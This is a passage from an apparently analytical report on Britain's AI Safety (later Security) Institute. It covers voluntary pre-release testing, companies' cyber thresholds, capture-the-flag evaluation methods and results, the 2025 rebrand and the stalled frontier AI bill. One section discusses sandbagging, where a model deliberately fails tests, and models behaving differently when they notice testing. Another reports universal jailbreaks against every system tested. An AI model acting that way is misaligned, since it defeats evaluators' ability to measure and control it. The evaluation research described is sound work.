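In February 2024 the Financial Times, as relayed by China Daily, reported that people close to the companies were urging the AI Safety Institute to test faster and pointing out that its findings could not legally oblige the companies to change or delay a release. Hogarth responded that the companies had agreed to government testing before release. The institute said the same in a progress report that month, and added that pre-deployment testing had started.

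According to a summary in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Politico reported in April that Google DeepMind had given the institute access to its models before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public model, without first giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that, as an American company, Meta should have to follow only American rules. Others in the industry worried that testing could leak trade secrets and delay their products.

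It is hard to say whether anyone broke a promise. Commenters on the newsletter disagreed. One suspected that the commitment was only the vague statement from the summit's testing session. Another thought the companies had probably made a verbal agreement and broken its spirit, but had not broken a specific written commitment. The published text supports this reading, and its phrase about models "developed within their countries" gives some support to Meta. But Sunak had publicly announced the deal with the companies' backing, and the companies that spoke to Politico did not deny having made one.

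Access then improved. Ilott and Leung reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models in its first year, although not necessarily before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all worked with it. AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. The best evidence for the voluntary approach is that two of the three companies Politico had criticised were giving early access within eight months, without a law requiring it.

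Companies could also withdraw their cooperation. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### Who published a cyber threshold?

It is easier to check whether companies published frameworks, because anyone can look. When the deadline passed in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had fallen short on at least part of the commitment.

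Four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by the end of 2025, and twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Those without one included Mistral AI and, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) noted, all three Chinese signatories. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

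Having a framework did not mean having a cyber threshold. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had not set one. xAI relied on training its models to refuse, on the grounds that outside testers had found them less capable than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks. Anthropic described the hacking abilities that would worry it but wrote that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Jackson and colleagues counted this as a threshold and METR did not. METR's reading seems better, since reaching that level would not have required Anthropic to adopt any particular safeguard. That leaves seven companies out of twenty:

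| Company | Main cyber threshold in late 2025: the model... |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| Google DeepMind | helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | takes over a fully patched corporate network, finds and exploits critical zero-days before defenders can fix them, or runs large-scale scams |
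| Microsoft | gives attackers of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| Amazon | lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| G42 | automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage |
| Magic | cuts an expert attacker's costs of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold, among other measures |

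These companies account for much of the frontier, so seven out of twenty understates the coverage. The bigger difficulty is that their thresholds measure different things. OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it would add. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. A regulator would also struggle to apply phrases such as "meaningful help" or "severe scale", and companies often rely on private tests that outsiders cannot check.

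The other frameworks had similar problems. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

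A promise to report publicly on a model's capabilities is more concrete. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking this promise, part of the Seoul commitments, by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). The campaign group PauseAI published the letter. The commitments provided no regulator to which the lawmakers could take their complaint.

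The signatories had also reserved the right to change their frameworks as the science developed, provided they explained why in public. In version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the cyber category, according to Anterola and colleagues, although it continued to test for hacking ability. It also gave up its pledge to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* noted that the company was not weakening its existing safeguards.

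Whether this breached the Seoul commitments is debatable. Anthropic explained the change publicly, as the signatories had agreed to do, but its promise not to deploy a model in extreme cases meant less once it had withdrawn the rule it wrote to carry out that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive explained the change by saying it made little sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

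## 2024 and 2025: how the institute tested models for hacking skill

The thresholds that companies wrote after the Seoul summit are useful only if somebody can measure how well a model hacks. The institute spent 2024 and 2025 working out how to do that by giving models hacking exercises of known difficulty and counting how many they solved. In that time, the best models went from solving exercises for high-school students to solving a few that would challenge an expert.

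### Choosing and grading the tasks

Most of the exercises were capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The task's author hides a "flag", usually a random string of text, in a target system, and the model has to break in and find it. Marking is easy because the model either submits the right string or doesn't.

The institute and its American counterpart gave the fullest account of the method in a joint technical report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Of the 47 tasks in the British suite, 15 came from a public competition for university students, and specialists in offensive hacking wrote the other 32 privately. Records of how human competitors had done on the public tasks helped the institute judge their difficulty. But a model might have seen solutions to those tasks during training, and the private tasks reduced that risk.

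The institute divided hacking into nine areas, such as finding flaws, exploiting them, working with networks and planning an attack. Expert reviewers then graded each task by the skill a person would need in each area.

| Level | Person who would have the skill | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical non-expert | A software engineer, say, with little or no security knowledge | Write a web page that tricks a visitor's browser into sending a request the visitor never intended |
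| 2. Apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years in cyber security | Use an unprotected terminal to steal login details, then use them to attack another machine |
| 3. Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | Gain administrator rights by exploiting three flaws (rated practitioner to expert) |
| 4. Expert | A veteran with deep knowledge of several areas | |
| 5 and 6. State | A moderately or well-resourced national government | No tasks at these levels |

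The grades are less precise than their job titles suggest. The institute did not guarantee that the tasks resembled the real work of an apprentice or a practitioner. One task could also have several grades. For example, breaking out of a restricted part of a Linux system counted as apprentice level for exploiting flaws but non-expert level for networks.

### Running the model and counting successes

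The institute ran each model as an agent. A program called a scaffold sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the model's actions so far. The model replied with some reasoning and a proposed command. The scaffold ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record and sent everything back to the model. This loop continued until the model found the flag or used up its budget.

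The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and Ghidra, which helps work out what a compiled program does. The virtual computer ran Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with standard hacking software. The institute kept its instructions short. In one example, it gave the model only the address where the flag was hidden and asked whether the model could find the flag.

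Before the test, staff tried the agent program on separate practice tasks and fixed faults that might make the model seem less capable than it was. Tuning the program on the test tasks would have inflated the score.

A model may solve a task once and fail it the next time, so the institute usually ran each task ten times. It could then measure success in two ways. The average success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, while "Pass@10" is the share of tasks solved in at least one of the ten attempts. For example, a model that succeeds 10, 10, 3, 1 and 0 times on five tasks has an average success rate of 48% (24 of 50 attempts) and a Pass@10 of 80% (four of five tasks).

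Neither figure gives the model's chance of solving a particular task. The model in the example always solves two of the five tasks and always fails one. The average is also very uncertain with so few tasks. Its standard error, which indicates how much the score might change with a different selection of tasks, is about 22 percentage points.

Pass@10 is the more useful measure when a hacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked and can easily try again. If a failed attempt would alert the victim, the average is a better guide.

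The institute also compared models with people by estimating how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which it published in May 2026. The institute used these times and each model's success rates to calculate a "time horizon", the length of task that the model could complete with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, meaning it would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the ones in the suite. The model itself might take more or less time.

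A capture-the-flag task usually tests a few skills in isolation, but a real intruder has to combine many. To test whether models can do this, the institute built cyber ranges, which are networks of computers that mimic an organisation an attacker might target. Each range contains a series of flags that mark stages of the attack, so testers can see how far a model gets.

### From school exercises to expert tasks

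The institute's first findings on hacking were mostly expert opinion. Before the Bletchley summit, it worked with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose specialists broke a cyber attack into separate tasks and compared a model's performance on each with experts'. In February 2024, the institute reported that models might help a novice with a limited number of these tasks. The study had no comparison group of people working without a model, so the institute could not tell how much a model helped.

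UK AISI published its first test scores in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. The institute tested five publicly available models, which it identified only by colours such as Red and Purple. It used 83 capture-the-flag problems for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 that its own experts had written. Each model had three attempts at each problem and needed to succeed only once.

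The best models solved more than half of the high-school problems. On the university ones, they could sometimes work out what compiled software did but made no progress on anything else. They did about as well on the private problems as on the public ones, which suggests that they had not simply memorised the answers.

By October 2024 the institute was also testing models before release, so it had to work to companies' launch dates. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out a plan for testing in stages. Staff would begin with automated tests, which needed one to two weeks including checks and a report. If these showed a worrying increase in ability, staff would spend another week or two adjusting the agent program and studying individual successes and failures. A large increase would justify several weeks of work by outside experts and perhaps trials with human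 volunteers. To save time, the institute designed its tests and drafted its reports before the model arrived. It did not yet know how often the quick tests would miss something the slow ones would have found.

The joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in November. The model solved 90% of the British institute's 29 non-expert tasks on the Pass@10 measure, compared with 82% for the previous version and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the 14 apprentice tasks it scored 36%, one task more than the previous version's 29%, while GPT-4o scored zero. All the models failed the three tasks graded practitioner level or above.

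Staff also returned to some of the failed tasks and gave the model hints or edited its commands, to see whether a person could get it past the point where it was stuck. One task was to corrupt a network's address records so that victims would be sent to an address the attacker chose. The model found every device on the network and came up with a correct plan, but could not carry it out even with help. In the task with three flaws, it consistently found two but made no progress with the cryptographic one, even after several hints.

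The American institute used a different set of 40 public competition problems, on which the upgraded Claude scored 32.5% and the best older model scored 35%. Together, the two sets of results show at most a small improvement in hacking skill.

In December the two institutes published their tests of OpenAI's o1, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the American problems o1 scored 45%, and it solved three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. It also kept solving problems late in a long run, when other models had mostly stopped making progress. No model solved any problem that had taken the fastest human team in the original competition longer than 75 minutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

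The British tests did not show the same improvement. In US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 scored 36% at apprentice level and the upgraded Claude scored 46%, though the technical report gives o1's score as 46% in one place and 36% in another. Claude's score had risen from 36% to 46% in a month, but the number of apprentice tasks had fallen from 14 to 13. Solving one more task would account for the whole increase, since five out of 14 is 36% and six out of 13 is 46%. The early version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools, so its score may have been too low.

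### The Trends Report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined two years of results from more than 30 models. The best models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time by late 2025. These figures are averages over repeated attempts, whereas the scores from the 2024 joint tests are for Pass@10, which is always at least as high. On a consistent measure, the improvement between late 2024 and late 2025 would therefore be larger than the rise from 36% or 46% to 50%.

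In 2025, the institute also tested the first model to complete any expert-level tasks. The institute defines these as requiring at least ten years of experience, but a UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described such a task as requiring "up to 10 years of experience". The institute's report describes apprentices as having under a year of experience in its summary, but one to three years in its glossary.

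The length of cyber tasks that models could complete in half of attempts rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. It called that figure an upper bound on the doubling time, so the growth may have been faster.

The estimate of eight months per doubling soon looked too slow. By February 2026 the institute's estimate was 4.7 months, counting only models since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. At that rate the length of task models can complete grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the earlier rate. Both estimates are based on a small number of models and tasks. The later one did not depend on any single model, since leaving one out moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the suite had just six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, so estimates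 for the longest tasks are very uncertain.

Models did much worse on the cyber range. The institute published results for the first three of nine flags in one range. Models were getting better at finding the first flag, the easiest of the three, but rarely found the second or third. The institute tested each flag separately, so even a model that could find all three might not have been able to carry out the whole attack.

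### What the scores mean for real attacks

A model that fails a task might have succeeded with more time or better tools, so failures are harder to interpret than successes. For the Trends Report, the institute spent two weeks improving the agent program around one leading model, without changing the model itself. The success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The best program also needed only about 13% of the tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) to reach a success rate of 25%.

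The token budget has a similar effect. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports the institute's work with the security company Irregular, found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. For its time horizons, the institute limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over the years, and acknowledged that this understated their abilities. In the joint tests of 2024, running the models cost far less than paying a person to do the same tasks, so a determined attacker could have afforded many more attempts.

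This would complicate a statutory cyber trigger based on test scores. Suppose the law required a developer to notify a regulator once its model solved half the apprentice-level tasks. A model that scored 43% with an ordinary agent program might pass 50% with a better one. Parliament or a regulator would have to specify the program, the budget and the tasks, and keep all three up to date. Otherwise, developers could choose the set-up that gave the lowest score.

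A model might also fail a test on purpose, which is known as "sandbagging". The institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of this and found none, although in a few cases a model had noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. The search relied on models writing down their intentions, so it would have missed a model that sandbagged without doing so.

Other features of the tests make models look more dangerous than they are. A capture-the-flag task always has a solution, while a real attacker may spend days on a system without knowing whether it has a usable flaw. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, acknowledged that the institute's ranges still had no active defenders and that models faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. A well-run company might stop an attack at the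 first such alert. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also argued that tests needed to include active defenders.

The 2024 suite also had no tests of social engineering (deceiving people into giving access), even though the government had said in its own discussion paper that most attackers get into organisations that way. A model could therefore have failed every technical task and still been very good at writing phishing emails. The suite did not test knowledge of critical infrastructure either.

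Most of these tests measured what a model could do alone, but in practice criminals work with it. Judging by the range results, 2025 models were not yet good at attacking a whole network unaided. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code that year did not need that ability, because its own people could do whatever the model could not.

The best way to measure that kind of help is a "human uplift" study, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others with only the internet. The Trends Report gave results from such a study in biology, where people without scientific training had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable laboratory plan if they used a model. It gave no equivalent result for hacking.

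The institute found a universal jailbreak, which works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested, so refusal training could not be relied on to make a capable model safe to release. Safeguards had improved mainly against biological misuse and were often much easier to get round for other requests. Even good safeguards on a closed model could delay misuse only for a limited time. The Trends Report cited outside estimates that openly available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

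### What happened to the results

The institute shared the most detail with the models' developers. After the tests it reported in May 2024, it sent each company detailed findings on its own model. In the joint tests of late 2024, the British and American institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before the models came out, so the companies at least had a chance to respond.

The companies did not have to act on the findings, and the decision on release remained theirs. The institute did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate. In their public summaries of the tests, including US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the two institutes named no change that either company had made because of the findings. A company could still have fixed a problem privately. The companies also had little reason to delay release, because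 the cyber scores were close to those of models already on sale.

Ilott and Leung argued that testing also gave governments evidence to use in deciding "if, when and how to intervene". The institute worked with the NCSC, which could turn the findings into advice for businesses.

From February 2024, the institute's policy was to publish only "a select portion" of its results and to withhold commercial secrets and material that was sensitive or related to national security. It kept details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. Staff used code names for the main AI companies and for each pre-release test, and could see only the information they needed for their work. In both joint tests of 2024, the institute withheld its biology findings, while the Americans published theirs.

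The institute had good reasons to keep the private tasks secret, because a developer could train a model on them and a criminal might learn from them. Withholding the models' names is harder to justify. The joint reports named the models, but the Trends Report did not, so readers could not tell which company had built the first model to complete an expert-level task. The institute said it wanted to show general trends, not to compare developers. It may also have wanted to protect its access, though it did not say so, since a company that can refuse testing has less reason to agree if the results might embarrass it.

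Voluntary access also affected the quality of the tests. In October 2024 the institute said it needed a version of each model that did not refuse harmful requests, the ability to train the model further, and regular discussions with the company's testers. More than a year later, it reported that it often still could not do the additional training, which an attacker can do with an open-weight model.

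The institute had also begun work on "capability thresholds", abilities that would signal a severe risk and "should trigger certain actions to mitigate risk". It wanted to decide in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed one. A hacking threshold defined this way would have supplied the condition for a statutory cyber trigger, but not the trigger's other parts. The Trends Report gave success rates for four levels of hacking task but set no score at which a developer had to act.

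## February 2025: from Safety Institute to Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government elected in July 2024, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute was 15 months old and already tested models for hacking skill, so it was unclear what would change besides the name.

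In the press release for the speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government listed the risks as people using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the NCSC.

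In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that state-sponsored hackers were already using AI to write malicious code and find flaws, and that criminals had stolen $25 million with the help of a live deepfake on a video call. He kept loss of control within the institute's remit and said it would be "catastrophic". He reported that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards, but promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

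Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". The institute's founding paper had already covered openly released systems, so this was less of a change than it sounded. His instruction also could not give the institute access to closed models before release. Kyle added that the government could not discuss the test results publicly but would share them with allies.

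### Paris and the Anthropic agreement

Three days before the speech, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits. France, China, India and other signatories promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more on national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said it was hard to tell what the government disagreed with. The minister Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated the government's explanation almost word for word in a letter to a peer that July.

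The American Vice-President, JD Vance, had told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry and that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". Kyle may have excluded free speech partly with Washington in mind, since the institute had not listed it among its original testing priorities and lost little by leaving it out. There is no direct evidence for this, and Downing Street denied that it had followed the Trump administration's lead on the declaration. Britain also signed a separate agreement on cybersecurity at the summit, so it was not retreating on hacking.

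The agreement with Anthropic was mostly about public services. Kyle signed it with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the day before he announced it alongside the new name. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)'s *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) committed the government and Anthropic to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They also planned to use Anthropic's data on how people use its models to study AI's effects on the economy.

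One paragraph of the memorandum concerned the institute. The institute and Anthropic would "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. Anthropic did not promise to submit any particular model for testing, and the memorandum was "voluntary, not legally binding". The government therefore could not have used it to make Anthropic submit its latest model when the company declined to do so in September 2026.

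DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for people looking for work. In July it also signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). DSIT was therefore responsible for testing these companies' models while also seeking their help with public services and economic growth.

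### What Kyle told Parliament

No Act of Parliament defined the institute's job, so Kyle could change its priorities without a vote. He explained the change afterwards in a letter dated 24 February to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

In the letter, Kyle (2025) gave the same list of risks and said the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. He left out his Munich promise about market access and his remark about keeping results private. He added that his department was already working on bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and a programme to help businesses adopt AI responsibly. He did not say that either would test new frontier models for bias.

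Kyle did not mention legal powers either. Three months earlier, Ilott and Leung had written that the government planned to put the institute on "a statutory footing", which they called a critical step towards giving it the power and independence it needed. That plan depended on the frontier AI bill, which the government never introduced.

In a written statement to Parliament on the same day as the letter, Kyle said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". A spokesperson for his department had gone further, telling the technology news site UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute" (*AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards*, 2025).

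The claim about bias is hard to reconcile with the institute's early work. In the institute's founding paper, the UK Government listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of early tests. The AI Safety Institute then ran an experiment in which a model gave careers advice to fictional teenagers. The model recommended that a teenager with affluent parents and an interest in French and history become a diplomat 93% of the time. It did so 13% of the time when the parents were less affluent, and usually suggested becoming a historian instead.

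Still, bias was a small part of the programme. When the institute published the experiment in February 2024, it already planned to concentrate on AI's psychological effects and its influence on people's beliefs. The department would have been more accurate if it had said that bias was never a *top* priority.

### The work before and after

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, is the clearest evidence of what changed. Most of its subjects were already part of the institute's work in 2024.

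| Subject | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | One of two areas of work on misuse | "Cyber misuse" |
| Chemical and biological risks | The other area of work on misuse | "Dual-use science" |
| Other crime | No separate area | "Criminal misuse" |
| Loss of control | "Autonomous systems" | "Autonomous systems" |
| Effects on people and society | "Societal impacts", with published work on bias | "Societal resilience" and "human influence", with bias not listed |
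| Protection against misuse | "Safeguards" | "Safeguard analysis" |

The institute reported that it had built more than 80 automated hacking tests. That figure is weak evidence of growth, because its first published tests, a year earlier, had used more problems. Its plans for more realistic tests, including cyber ranges with industrial control systems, are better evidence. It also planned human uplift studies to measure how much AI helps less skilled people hack. Separately, the institute was studying how to give defenders access to useful AI capabilities that attackers would not have.

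These plans addressed known weaknesses in the earlier tests, so the institute might well have made them under its old name. Its technical research staff had also been growing before the change, from 23 in February 2024 to over 30 by May.

### The criminal misuse team

The new team's job was to find out where AI gave criminals more help than they could already get from the internet or the dark web. With government partners, the institute wrote a set of questions about how to commit crimes, such as embezzling from a company without its auditors noticing. It put many variations of these questions to different models, then used another model to grade each answer as a refusal, substantial help or insubstantial help.

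The institute acknowledged that these tests used only text and a single question at a time. A fraudster can ask follow-up questions, and cloning a relative's voice takes more than text. The tests also measured whether a model would answer, not whether the answer would help anybody commit the crime. The institute planned to add audio, images and video, and to run uplift studies with human participants. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) extended this kind of testing to conversations of several turns.

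In July 2025, nearly five months after Kyle launched the team, the AI Security Institute was still advertising for someone to lead the work, according to its *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*.

Its work on child sexual abuse did lead to a change in the law. It is a crime to create child sexual abuse images for any purpose, so developers could not directly test whether their models would produce them. In November 2025 the government introduced measures that would let it authorise selected organisations to run these tests under strict conditions. The institute helped shape the measures, as it explained in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, and wrote a safety protocol for developers with the charity Thorn. But the new law permits developers to test without requiring them to, so it is not a model for a statutory cyber trigger.

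The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds raised this weakness in the Commons in May 2026. She said the institute's pre-release analysis of models had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review "our voluntary approach". The minister replied that many of those cases were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law.

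### Budget and powers

The institute's budget does not suggest a major new mission. DSIT (2025) allocated it £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, a cut of 9% before inflation. It described the £60 million as enough to "maintain current operations". This roughly fits the government's 2023 promise to maintain funding until the end of the decade. In November 2026 AISI's website still listed its funding as £66 million a year, although the plan for 2026–27 was £60 million.

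The institute also launched a £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025, with grants of up to £200,000 for outside research on subjects such as AI misuse and protecting critical systems (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). It had been funding outside research since before the renaming.

The institute gained no legal powers. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give it any, and the minister Feryal Clark offered none. Her reply, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, made the same case for existing regulators that Lloyd would make to peers in October. Kyle had made cyber attack one of the institute's main concerns but had not set a level of hacking ability at which a developer would have to act.

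### Sharper focus or wrong turn?

Press reports differed on whether the institute's remit had grown or shrunk. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a broader role that now included crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described a "significant shift" away from ethics and towards countering cyber threats. Both were partly right, because Kyle had added a team to the institute and excluded a subject from its work.

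Supporters liked the emphasis on serious harm. In SC UK's *More Than a Name*, Suzanne Button of the software company Elastic called it a pragmatic approach to immediate risks, but said its impact would depend on practical safeguards and clear regulation. The best argument for a narrower remit is that the institute could not test everything. Equality law already covered discrimination by an employer or lender that used AI, but no regulator was responsible for a model's hacking ability.

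Birtwistle told The Independent that the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed" (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn people against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

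These objections are strongest on bias. The institute's 2025 agenda still covered other harms to the public, including manipulation by chatbots, emotional dependence on them, and threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was worried about the use of frontier AI in defence. Khlaaf (2025) took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and national security uses of the technology. Khlaaf argued that such models had security flaws of their own and that adversaries could extract sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf also warned that the models might be approved before they were ready, after only superficial checks in the name of security.

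The announcement only partly supports this reading. Kyle said the laboratory would help to assess scientific capabilities that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, which is different from preparing models for military use. But in July 2025 he also proposed that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, shift its focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability, according to Lloyd's parliamentary answer *Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

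Khlaaf also argued that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships", and the Anthropic agreement gave critics a better case on this point. The institute tested Anthropic's models, and the minister in charge of the institute had signed the agreement just before announcing its new name. There is no public evidence that the agreement made any test less strict. But the institute was not legally independent of the minister, which made it harder to show that commercial interests would not influence its work.

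Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the new name "achieves little", because the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats. Bhatti would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that helped people use AI. Bhatti was mostly right about hacking, since the institute tested for it in much the same way under the new name.

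## 2024 to May 2026: the frontier AI bill that was promised and not introduced

The frontier AI bill, which Labour promised before it took office, was supposed to put the institute on a statutory footing. Ministers repeated the promise for well over a year but never published a draft, and they left the bill out of their plans for the parliamentary session that opened in May 2026. The Conservatives had accepted in February 2024 that binding rules would be needed, and they said more in public than Labour later did about which models the rules would cover.

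### The Conservative plan of February 2024

Three months after the Bletchley summit, Sunak's government published its response to a consultation on AI regulation. The response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), said that every country would eventually need "some mandatory measures" and that Britain would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

The UK government wanted existing regulators to oversee most AI systems, but considered general-purpose models an exception. These models did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and a business that used one might be badly placed to spot or reduce its risks. The government concluded that the developers of these models had "the least clear legal responsibilities", although the models posed some of the greatest potential risks. Its examples of malicious use included cyber attacks.

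Any new law would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful models. The government proposed identifying these developers with "dynamic thresholds" that it could adjust quickly as the technology advanced. The first thresholds might combine the computing power used to train a model with "capability benchmarking", which meant testing the model in areas where high ability would bring high risk.

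The government did not name those areas or explain how the two measures would combine. Suppose the limits were 10^26 training operations and success at half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks. If a model had to exceed both, a developer could train a smaller model that hacked very well and have no duties under the law. If exceeding either was enough, the law would also cover an enormous model that could barely hack.

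This was still the closest a British government came in these years to proposing a statutory cyber trigger. The government also asked whether "certain capabilities" should "trigger controls on open release". Such controls would have mattered for hacking because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Possible duties included managing risks, being transparent about training data and preventing misuse. The government did not settle who would enforce them or with what powers.

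Ministers also said they would legislate only if they found that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, that they could not rely on all the relevant companies to carry out voluntary measures, and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. They would also need to be confident that new rules would reduce risk significantly without unduly holding back innovation and competition. The Conservatives lost power in July 2024 without proposing a law.

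### Labour's promise

In February 2024 Labour's Peter Kyle, then in opposition, proposed replacing the voluntary code with a statutory one. According to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, companies would have had to share testing data with the government and tell it about systems above a certain level of capability.

In its manifesto for the July election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The wording had softened by the King's Speech on 17 July, as Jones (2026) pointed out in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. The government would now "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers. *The King's Speech 2024* (UK government, 2024) gives the name of a bill in brackets after the promise on employment rights, but not after the one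 on AI.

Kyle gave more detail nine days later in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). The law would put the institute on a statutory footing and apply to a small number of developers, with a focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". It would create no new rules for people who used AI. Kyle said it would help growth by ending uncertainty for developers, and that a consultation would follow "shortly". According to Computing, he also assured technology companies that the law would not become a "Christmas tree bill", to which everybody adds an extra measure.

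In November he told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary testing agreements were working but needed to become legally binding on the leading developers, Tech Monitor reported. He expected to legislate in 2025.

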